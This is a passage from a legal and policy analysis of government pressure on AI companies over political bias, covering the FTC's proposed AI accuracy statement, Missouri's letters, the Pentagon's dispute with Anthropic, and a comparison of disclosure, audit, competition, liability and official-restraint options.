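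The evidence about consumers is thin. The 90 percent figure comes from a magazine column about an Anthropic report that found 8.7 percent of users checked facts and claims that mattered. People may skip checking because they trust the answer, but they may also be busy or not care much. The FTC offers no survey of whether anyone expects a chatbot to be politically neutral. Szóka and colleagues also foresee a circular case in which the government requires vendors to promise neutrality to win contracts, then treats the promise as proof of what consumers want. They argue that the FTC couldn't presume a promise mattered to buyers if the company had made it under government pressure.

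Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation object to the remedy. The FTC acted against DoNotPay for falsely claiming that its chatbot could replace a lawyer, and the usual remedy for a false claim is to stop making it. Under the new theory, a company would have to rebuild its model to fit the FTC's reading of its marketing or announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy. Forcing a company to say that about itself also raises a compelled speech problem. The groups ask readers to imagine an agency giving newspapers the same choice.

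They also think the proposal favours one side, because its examples of distortion are "equity" and the correction of historical injustices. Its general wording would equally cover a company that secretly slanted its model to the right, since it mentions developers who pursue their own or their employees' political agendas. But the FTC chooses whom to sue, and the examples suggest which slant it would look for first. A later commission could use the same reasoning against models that it thought were wrong about vaccines or the climate.

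The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026), which approaches the question from civil rights law, thinks the First Amendment protects OpenAI's Model Spec because it sees the document as a set of editorial decisions, like a social media company's content rules. The ACLU does not extend that protection to a model that screens tenants or job applicants, because turning someone away for their race is conduct rather than speech. On this view, the FTC is wrong both to propose policing what chatbots say and to attack state laws about what automated systems do.

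The ACLU also disputes that such laws make systems less accurate. A LinkedIn algorithm once recommended men over women because the men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting for that would have made the recommendations more accurate. The example shows that a fairer system can also be more accurate, though not that it always is.

Critics on the free-market right share the FTC's concern about state AI laws but object to its approach to speech. In its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the R Street Institute worries that companies will have to follow dozens of different AI laws, and counts more than 1,800 pending measures. It wants the FTC to address state interference in interstate commerce "without engaging in algorithmic speech policing". TechFreedom, the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also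 oppose the proposal, though its critics agree on little else.

The Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed, with no effective date, at the end of August 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have made it final since. Even a final statement would not have the force of law, so the FTC would have to sue a company and persuade a judge to accept its reading of Section 5. But a company may change its behaviour long before that. Steptoe has already suggested that businesses check whether their public claims about accuracy match what they train their models to do, and document how they make steering decisions. That is sensible advice about advertising, but it could also lead a cautious company to drop an instruction just because an official might call it ideological.

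### Where persuasion becomes coercion

Officials can pressure a company without issuing an order that it could challenge. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about chatbots that had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the answers might break the state's law on deceptive business practices and demanded internal documents about how the companies shape their models' responses. He also suggested that the companies might not deserve the protection from liability that Section 230 gives platforms.

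A ranking of presidents is an opinion, so a consumer-protection case would have faced Muris's objection to the Fox petition. Microsoft's chatbot had reportedly declined to give a ranking. Bailey left for a post at the FBI that September, and no lawsuit over the rankings seems to have followed. The letters could still have had an effect, since a company can avoid another letter by training its model to refuse such questions.

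Bailey's office had recently argued the other side of this issue when it sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. That case and two others set out most of the law on informal government pressure.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but its notices reminded distributors that it recommended prosecutions, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the listed books. One distributor stopped selling them. The Supreme Court held that this was a system of censorship, even though distributors were technically free to ignore the notices. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories rely on the case to argue that a non-binding FTC statement can also suppress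 speech.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the association alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a speaker and try to persuade others to agree, but they may not threaten to use their legal powers to punish or suppress the speaker's views. To decide whether a message is a threat, judges consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the recipient, whether the message mentions consequences, and how the recipient understood it.

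The association gained little from the ruling. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo did not have to pay damages, because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

The Supreme Court dismissed Missouri's own case, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), by six votes to three without deciding whether the Biden administration had put too much pressure on platforms. The states and users who sued had to show that a particular official's pressure had caused a particular platform to restrict their posts, and that this was likely to happen again. They couldn't, largely because the platforms had their own reasons for removing such posts and had begun doing so before the officials got involved.

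Bailey's letters look fairly coercive under *Vullo*. He had the power to sue, named a law the companies might have broken, and demanded documents. But under *Murthy*, almost nobody except the companies could have challenged the letters. A user whose chatbot stopped ranking presidents would have to prove that Bailey caused the change, when the company might have decided on its own that such rankings were silly. That would be hard, because AI companies revise their models constantly and users see only the result.

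Government coercion is easier to prove when officials publicly take credit for it. Techdirt describes an April 2026 ruling that Pam Bondi, then attorney general, violated the First Amendment by demanding that platforms remove speech. She had taken credit on Fox News after making the demands. Techdirt also reports that a court found in May that an FTC investigation of a transgender health nonprofit was unconstitutional, and that the FTC sued the group a month later. A company that defeats an investigation in court may therefore still face further action from the same agency.

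### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government's harshest action against an AI company began with a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept these restrictions. In early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers whose products an adversary might use for spying or sabotage. The designation also keeps other contractors from using Claude in their military work, so it goes further than if the Pentagon had just stopped buying Claude.

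Government buyers have wide freedom to choose their suppliers but less freedom to punish them. In 1996 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for speech. The case involved a rubbish hauler who had criticised his county's officials. The government can still win if it shows it would have ended the contract anyway.

Anthropic challenged two designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's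 *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that on 13 October the company asked for a rehearing. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not what Claude tells the public about topics such as tariffs. The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in knowing that a supplier can't change how a system behaves in the middle of an operation. But every developer can influence its own models, and a behaviour specification publicly records how it intends to do so. If that ability alone justified a designation, officials could designate any AI company whose politics they disliked and cite security as the reason. Much will therefore depend on how closely courts examine officials' motives.

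### How the new tools compare with the fairness doctrine

| Tool | Source of leverage | What the company must avoid | Who starts a case | When a court can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness doctrine | The station's licence | Leaving out major views on a controversial issue | Usually a listener or campaign group | After an FCC decision; either side could appeal |
| Federal contract terms | Government business | Favouring "ideological dogmas" | The agency that buys the model | In a contract dispute or a challenge to the terms |
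| FTC statement | Lawsuits under Section 5 | "Undisclosed ideological objectives" | The FTC | Mainly once the FTC investigates or sues |
| Missouri letters | State consumer-protection law | Unclear | One elected official | If the company resists or sues |
| Supply-chain designation | Exclusion from military work | Being a security risk | The Pentagon | After the designation, if the company sues |

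No AI company faces a penalty under these tools as severe as losing a broadcast licence. If a developer lost every federal contract, its models could still answer the public's questions.

In most other respects the fairness doctrine was more restrained than the FTC's proposal, because the FCC deferred to any reasonable judgement a station made in good faith. The proposal would not give companies that protection. The statement concedes in a footnote that the line between bias and its absence "may be difficult to draw", and it doesn't say how much deference a developer's judgement would get.

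Presidents Kennedy and Nixon also had to work partly through other people. Kennedy's allies needed a committee to demand airtime and a station to refuse it before the FCC could act. Bailey needed only chatbot answers to one question about presidents, which anyone can get in a minute.

The fairness doctrine also let the public appeal when the regulator favored a broadcaster, as the United Church of Christ did over the segregationist station WLBT. Private citizens can't sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act. If the FTC pursued a company whose model leaned left and ignored one whose model leaned right, users of the second model could complain to the agency but couldn't force it to act.

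## The options for accountability compared

Some ways of holding AI companies to account depend much less on what officials choose to pursue than an FTC case does. A law could make companies publish more about how they shape their models' answers, or make them keep promises they have already published. It could also give users more control over a model, or more rivals to switch to. How such laws would fare in court depends heavily on whether judges see a behaviour specification as an editorial policy, a carrier's terms, a public duty or a product design.

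### Publishing specifications, prompts and test results

A disclosure law could require a company to publish its behaviour specification, the system prompts in its own products, a dated record of changes to both, and the results of its political bias tests. A reader could then see, for example, that a company had rewritten its instructions on immigration a week before an election. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI already publish some of this by choice. A law would matter most for companies that publish little, and when a company that usually publishes wants to withhold something.

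Disclosure of system prompts is the easiest requirement to defend. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that a prompt already exists, so the company wouldn't have to write anything new or take a side. They cite a 2026 study in which 89 percent of participants wanted at least some transparency about system prompts. They would also accept a standard fact sheet for each model, similar to a nutrition label. But they think it is too early to require test scores, because reviews keep finding that AI tests don't measure what they are meant to. For now, they would use tests to back up claims that companies choose to make.

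Requiring companies to disclose only their system prompts would leave a large gap. A company that wanted to hide a slant could delete the instruction from the system prompt and train the slant into the model instead. To close the gap, a law would also have to cover the instructions that the company gives its raters in post-training. Those documents already exist, but the company would have a better case for calling them trade secrets than it would for its system prompt.

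American media law has long imposed disclosure duties. In 1912 Congress required newspapers that used cheap postal rates to name their owners and label paid articles as advertisements, and the Supreme Court upheld the law a year later. Radio stations have had to announce who paid for a programme since 1927, and they still do, nearly forty years after the fairness doctrine ended. These rules have probably lasted because they can be enforced without anyone deciding whether an article or programme was fair. They are imperfect precedents for AI, since the newspapers received a postal subsidy and the stations held licences.

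### What a state can make a company say

A disclosure law compels speech, so the state has to justify it under the First Amendment. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure. Under the test, a state may compel a commercial disclosure if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and not unduly burdensome. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) says that most laws courts judge by this test survive.

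Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to other compelled commercial speech and strict scrutiny to compelled speech that isn't commercial. A company fighting a disclosure law will therefore try to show that the disclosure is controversial or isn't commercial.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the first of those arguments easier. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is controversial. Courts have since extended this reasoning to scientific disputes and struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods.

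A behaviour specification covers many controversial subjects. The state could still argue that what a company told its model about abortion is a fact, even though people disagree about abortion itself. Judges have split over a very similar argument in two social media cases.

California's AB 587 required large platforms to report twice a year on how their terms of service defined and dealt with hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*). The social network X sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* the Ninth Circuit held that the reports were not commercial speech and that the law would probably fail strict scrutiny (Smith, 2024). The court reasoned that a company's view on whether posts about election fraud are misinformation is protected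 opinion, and that writing this view into a policy doesn't make it commercial speech (quoted on Eric Goldman's blog, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, 2024).

Read literally, that would also protect an AI company's specification. But the same judges suggested that a state could make platforms publish their terms of service and existing moderation policies. California's mistake was to choose the categories and make companies explain themselves in those terms. A law requiring an AI company to publish the specification it uses would be safer than one requiring it to explain how its model treats misinformation.

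New York passed a law covering nearly the same categories, and X sued there too. Judge John Cronan dismissed the case on 26 August 2026, holding that the law only made companies "speak truthfully about their offerings", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reports that Cronan thought the required information was factual and uncontroversial, the conclusion the Ninth Circuit had rejected. In June, New York's highest court had considered another state law, on "hateful conduct" online. Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026) explains that the court read this law as letting platforms use their own definitions, which should help it survive a federal challenge. Whether such laws survive therefore seems to depend a good deal on who writes the definitions.

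The most useful recent ruling concerns two California climate laws. On 9 November 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel treated their requirements differently, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). Large companies must report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because investors use these facts. The court thought California probably could not make them report emissions by their suppliers and customers. It also objected that requiring them to assess how climate change threatens their business compelled "subjective ideological assessments".

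The same division works surprisingly well for AI:

- A system prompt, or a count of the requests a chatbot refused, is a fact about the company's own operations.
- The slant of services that other businesses build on the model is closer to a supplier's emissions.
- A report on whether the model is politically biased, and what that might do to democracy, looks like the climate risk assessment.

The court also considered whether California could get the information in other ways. For suppliers' emissions, it pointed to voluntary reports and the state's own estimates, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). An AI company could likewise argue that a state wanting bias scores should test the chatbot itself, since anyone can. That argument is weaker for system prompts, because outsiders can't reliably reconstruct them.

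In a pending case about AI itself, xAI is suing to block California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal let the law stand for the time being. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare models, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer* and warned that xAI might still win. The Ninth Circuit took up xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). xAI wants courts to confine *Zauderer* to correcting misleading advertisements or to speech that proposes a sale. The Institute for Law & AI warns that this would cast doubt on many other proposed AI transparency rules. The Knight Institute, a free-speech group, supports the law. Its brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026),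 argues that the public needs this information as citizens as well as consumers.

Mei expects courts applying current doctrine to strike down even rules that make platforms disclose how they recommend content. The climate ruling suggests that this is too pessimistic about rules requiring only plain facts. Courts would probably uphold a law requiring companies to publish their existing prompts and specifications, although the requirement to publish prompts is legally safer. They would probably strike down a law requiring companies to assess their own political bias.

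### Holding a company to its own document

Publishing a specification is more useful if the company faces consequences for breaking its promises. An independent auditor with access to the company's prompts, training instructions and test records could compare its conduct with the specification, or a consumer-protection agency could sue over a specific false promise.

| Promise | How the auditor would check it | Could it support a penalty? |
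|---|---|---|
| "We never use system prompts in our own app to favour a party" | Read every prompt from the past year | Yes |
| "The model refuses matching requests from left and right at rates within three points of each other" | Send many matched pairs and count refusals | Yes |
| "Our new model scored 97 percent on our even-handedness test" | Inspect the records and rerun the test | Yes, if the company made up the score |
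| "The model gives opposing views equal depth and rigour" | Have graders compare the answers | Only in extreme cases |
| "The model uses good judgement on sensitive subjects" | No agreed method | No |

OpenAI's promise not to slant ChatGPT through system messages resembles the option in the first row, but it covers only intentional slanting. An auditor who found a prompt telling ChatGPT to describe tariffs in the government's words would still need internal messages to learn why it was there. Anthropic's promise of even-handedness fits mostly in the fourth row. Both companies now leave more to the model's judgement, so compliance with their documents may be getting harder to audit.

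The FTC has already brought narrow cases of the kind in the third row. In 2024 and 2025 it acted against companies over claims about the accuracy of a detector for AI-written text, the effectiveness of a weapons scanner, and facial recognition. Each company had made a testable claim about what its product could do. The records that new state laws require will also give lawyers more evidence. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that lawyers may compare these records with what a company tells investors and the public.

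This approach fits the view of a specification as a product design, but it doesn't require a court to reject the editorial view. A newspaper that is free to be one-sided still can't lie to advertisers about its circulation. In 1914, American publishers, advertisers and agencies set up an independent bureau to audit circulation figures because advertisers had stopped believing them. The bureau checked those figures without reviewing the newspapers' editorials.

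However, officials who dislike a speaker can use a broken promise as the reason to punish it. WXUR, a conservative religious radio station near Philadelphia, lost its licence partly because its owners had misrepresented their plans.

The bigger difficulty is that companies can stop making promises. OpenAI deliberately publishes goals that its models don't yet meet. If every gap could lead to a lawsuit, its lawyers would soon replace "fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" with something like "we aim to be helpful". A legislature could limit this retreat by requiring companies to publish their goals but penalising them only for knowingly contradicting those goals, such as by secretly instructing a model to favour one party. A company whose model fell short because its training hadn't worked would not break the law. Courts would probably uphold penalties for breaking measurable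 promises. They would be much more sceptical if the audit became an official review of whether answers were balanced.

### What European law requires

The European Union already requires several things that American courts might block. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, and the threshold for designation is 45 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so the additional duties had not yet taken effect in early December.

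OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and public debate. It will also have to pay for independent audits, publish a database of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that researchers at AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, are already using the same right of access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers from news sites. A US court asked to treat AI Overviews as a bottleneck would want such evidence, which may come from Europe.

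It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering the search function but not the chat function. If so, it would not cover an answer about abortion that ChatGPT wrote without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess anyway. Stan also points out that designating ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI a shield from liability.

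An American version of the EU's risk assessment would probably fail in court. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made online businesses report on the risk of children seeing harmful but lawful content. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the court said the rule "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". The EU's assessment also covers adults and effects on political debate.

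Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents that describe their main design choices and what they designed the model to optimise for, and must give them to regulators on request. Much of a behaviour specification would fit that description. Giving the documents to regulators in confidence protects trade secrets, but the public learns nothing from them and officials can use them to press the company in private. Given how American officials have used private pressure, publication seems safer for the United States.

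German media law comes closest to a balance duty. Since 2020, a media treaty between the German states has covered services that select and present other people's journalism to more than a million monthly users in Germany. These services must publish their main selection criteria. Those with great influence over which journalism people see also may not discriminate against particular outlets. Systematically departing from the published criteria without good reason counts as discrimination. An affected outlet can complain to a media authority independent of the government.

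The German rule protects outlets rather than opinions, and it may not cover chatbots. The treaty's definition excludes services that merge items into a single offering of their own, which is arguably what a chatbot does when it turns five articles into one answer. In the United States, *Moody* would be a serious obstacle to such a rule, because choosing which sources to show is the kind of editing the Supreme Court protected in that case. The decision also bars American governments from overriding private speakers to pursue a better balance of views, whereas the European Court of Human Rights has called the state the ultimate guarantor of media pluralism.

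### Letting users choose

A law could let users decide how a model's answers are balanced. It could require companies to offer settings that change how a model handles politics, to let users transfer its memory of them to a rival, or to let users load someone else's specification for the model's behavior. A newspaper, church or trade union could publish a specification for its readers or members to use with ChatGPT.

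The legal support for this option comes mostly from the view that AI is infrastructure. The history of telephone regulation is encouraging. The Hush-A-Phone and Carterfone rulings let customers attach devices that AT&T hadn't approved, and since 2003, Americans have been able to keep their mobile number when they switch carriers. Both rules made phone companies open a connection without affecting what anyone said on the phone.

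Requiring portable memory would be much like requiring portable phone numbers. The company would export facts about the user in a form that rivals could read, and a court would probably treat that as ordinary business regulation. Requiring a company to accept outside specifications is legally riskier, because its own model would have to write things the company objects to. But OpenAI already lets businesses steer its models' viewpoint, so it would have trouble arguing that providing the same service to ordinary users violates its freedom of speech. A law that gave users only the options a company already sells to developers might well survive a free speech challenge.

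Giving users a choice would make them freer, but they wouldn't necessarily hear more than one side. Most people never change a default, so the company's own standards would still determine what most users read about abortion. Many of those who do choose would pick a chatbot whose answers match their views, as many talk radio listeners chose stations that matched theirs.

### Access duties, competition law and separation

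An access duty would forbid a company from refusing developers or users because of their political views. It also depends on the infrastructure view, but mostly on the part about customers rather than content. The District of Columbia already bans businesses open to the public from discriminating by political affiliation.

An AI company would probably cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create websites for same-sex weddings, because the sites would be her own expression. The designer said she would work for gay clients on other projects, so the case helps a company that refuses to write a particular message, but not one that closes an activist's account. Courts would probably uphold a duty limited to accounts and contracts but strike down a duty to fulfil every lawful request.

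Courts can apply competition law without deciding what a specification is. In 1945 the Associated Press argued that the First Amendment protected rules that let its members keep local rivals out of the agency. The Supreme Court disagreed, because freedom to publish doesn't include freedom to combine to stop others from publishing. Two years earlier it had upheld FCC rules that pushed NBC to sell one of its two radio networks, which became ABC. The sale gave listeners another independent network, and officials didn't have to review any scripts to bring it about.

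Europe has gone further on data sharing. In July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to share search data with rivals, and chatbots with search functions can qualify, according to Search Engine Journal. Now that ChatGPT counts as a search engine, Vermeulen and Lemoine think it might one day also face the EU's stricter rules for dominant digital companies.

Structural separation, the strongest version, would bar a company that sells access to a model from competing with the customers who build on it. Congress did something similar in 1906, when it stopped railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Anthropic would have to choose between selling Claude to companies that make coding assistants and selling its own coding assistant. That would remove the motive for cutting off a customer like Windsurf, but it would break up products that many people like, and there is little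 evidence of harm so far.

More competitors won't necessarily bring more viewpoints. ABC, CBS and NBC covered politics in much the same way for decades, and most competing AI models seem to share a political leaning. Officials can also use merger approval as political leverage, as the Skydance deal showed. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation still prefer antitrust enforcement to rules on accuracy, and they seem right, because a court can at least check an antitrust case against evidence about markets.

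### Suing over particular harms

Liability lets the injured person start the case, so it doesn't depend on an official choosing whom to pursue. It fits the product view most easily but is also compatible with the editorial view.

People who can sue may still lose. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI, and in 2025 a Georgia court ruled against him. The journalist had soon realised the claim was false, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters could not show that the company was at fault or that he had suffered any loss. The publisher in Munich did much better under German law.

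Legislatures could make such cases easier by confirming that Section 230 doesn't cover text a company's own model generates, or by requiring companies to correct a false statement once the victim reports it. Courts would probably accept both, as long as plaintiffs still had to prove fault where the Constitution requires it. But liability can't do much about political slant, because a lopsided answer about tariffs doesn't injure anyone in a way a court would recognise.

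### A publicly funded model

Government could also fund its own model and leave private companies alone. Switzerland did this on a modest scale in 2025, when two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with published training data. An American version would raise few First Amendment problems at first, because government may fund speech and needn't be neutral when it speaks for itself.

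Public broadcasting shows what might happen later. Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 to pass federal money to stations while protecting them from political interference. The statute required "strict adherence to objectivity and balance" in controversial programmes, but an appeals court held in 1975 that the FCC could not enforce this requirement. That left the budget as the main means of control. In 2025, after Republicans had accused public stations of bias for years, Congress withdrew about $1.1 billion that it had already approved, and the corporation shut down.

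A public model would need money that a hostile Congress couldn't easily take back, such as an endowment, and a board that no single president could replace. A foundation or group of universities could run it instead, which would make it safer from politicians but more dependent on donors. The model would have to be good enough for people to use, and keeping up with the leading companies is expensive. It might still be worth having as a comparison with those companies' models, if its developers published everything from the training data to the raters' instructions.

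### Limits on officials

The remaining option is to regulate the government. A law could forbid officials from threatening AI companies over lawful answers, require officials to log and publish their requests to the companies, and let injured people sue. This option assumes only that a company or its users have some right to be free of government pressure, and everyone except the strictest supporters of the product view accepts that. Courts would have little reason to object, because a government may restrict how its own officials use their powers.

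The history makes the need fairly clear. Kennedy's White House worked through a committee whose origins it concealed, and Nixon's aides met network heads in private. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship". Mei compares it with what followed, including the exclusion of the Associated Press from White House events because it wouldn't adopt the president's name for the Gulf of Mexico. An order that only the president enforces does little when the president's allies apply the pressure.

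Current remedies are weak. People can sue state officials for damages, but officials often escape liability, as Maria Vullo did in New York. Against federal officials, a 2022 Supreme Court decision rules out damages for First Amendment retaliation unless Congress allows them. The White House's AI framework of March 2026 says that Americans should be able to seek redress when agencies try to censor AI platforms or dictate what they say. A statute providing that redress would fill a gap. A public log would also help, because the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost largely because they couldn't prove that a particular official had caused a particular decision.

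Such a law would need exceptions. Officials have good reasons to tell a company privately that criminals are using its model or that the model gives the wrong date for an election. They could log those contacts and publish the records after a delay.

### The options side by side

The table includes a direct duty of balance for comparison.

| Option | What it would require | Legal view it depends on | What the record suggests | Would US courts uphold it? |
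|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing prompts and specifications | Release existing documents and a record of changes | Easiest under the product view | Ownership and sponsorship rules have lasted about a century | Probably, if the state adds no categories of its own |
| Publishing bias tests | Release scores, questions and grading instructions | Product | Tests are still immature | Uncertain; a required self-assessment would probably fail |
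| Enforcing a company's own promises | Audits, or suits over specific false claims | Product, but compatible with editorial | Circulation audits worked; WXUR shows the risk of selective punishment | Probably for measurable promises; vague ones would fail |
| EU-style risk assessment | Study and reduce effects on elections and debate | Public duty | Too new to judge for chatbots | Probably not |
| User choice | Settings, portable memory, outside specifications | Infrastructure | Portable phone numbers worked; many listeners chose one-sided radio | Portable memory, probably; outside specifications, uncertain |
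| Access duties | No refusal of customers for their views | Infrastructure | Telephone companies lived with similar duties | Probably for accounts and contracts, not for every request |
| Competition law and separation | Open markets; possibly split models from applications | None | Created ABC, but not much variety of opinion | Yes, with evidence of harm to competition |
| Liability | Compensation for false or dangerous answers | Product or editorial | Libel law coexists with a free press but doesn't correct slant | Yes, with proof of fault where the Constitution requires it |
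| Public model | Stable funding and an independent board | None | Congress cut off public broadcasting | Yes |
| Limits on officials | Bans on threats, public logs, a right to sue | Some protected speaker or listener | Presidents of both parties used private pressure | Yes |
| Duty of balance | Even treatment of political views | Public duty, or a product with no protected speaker | Partisans exploited it, and some stations avoided controversy | Probably not |
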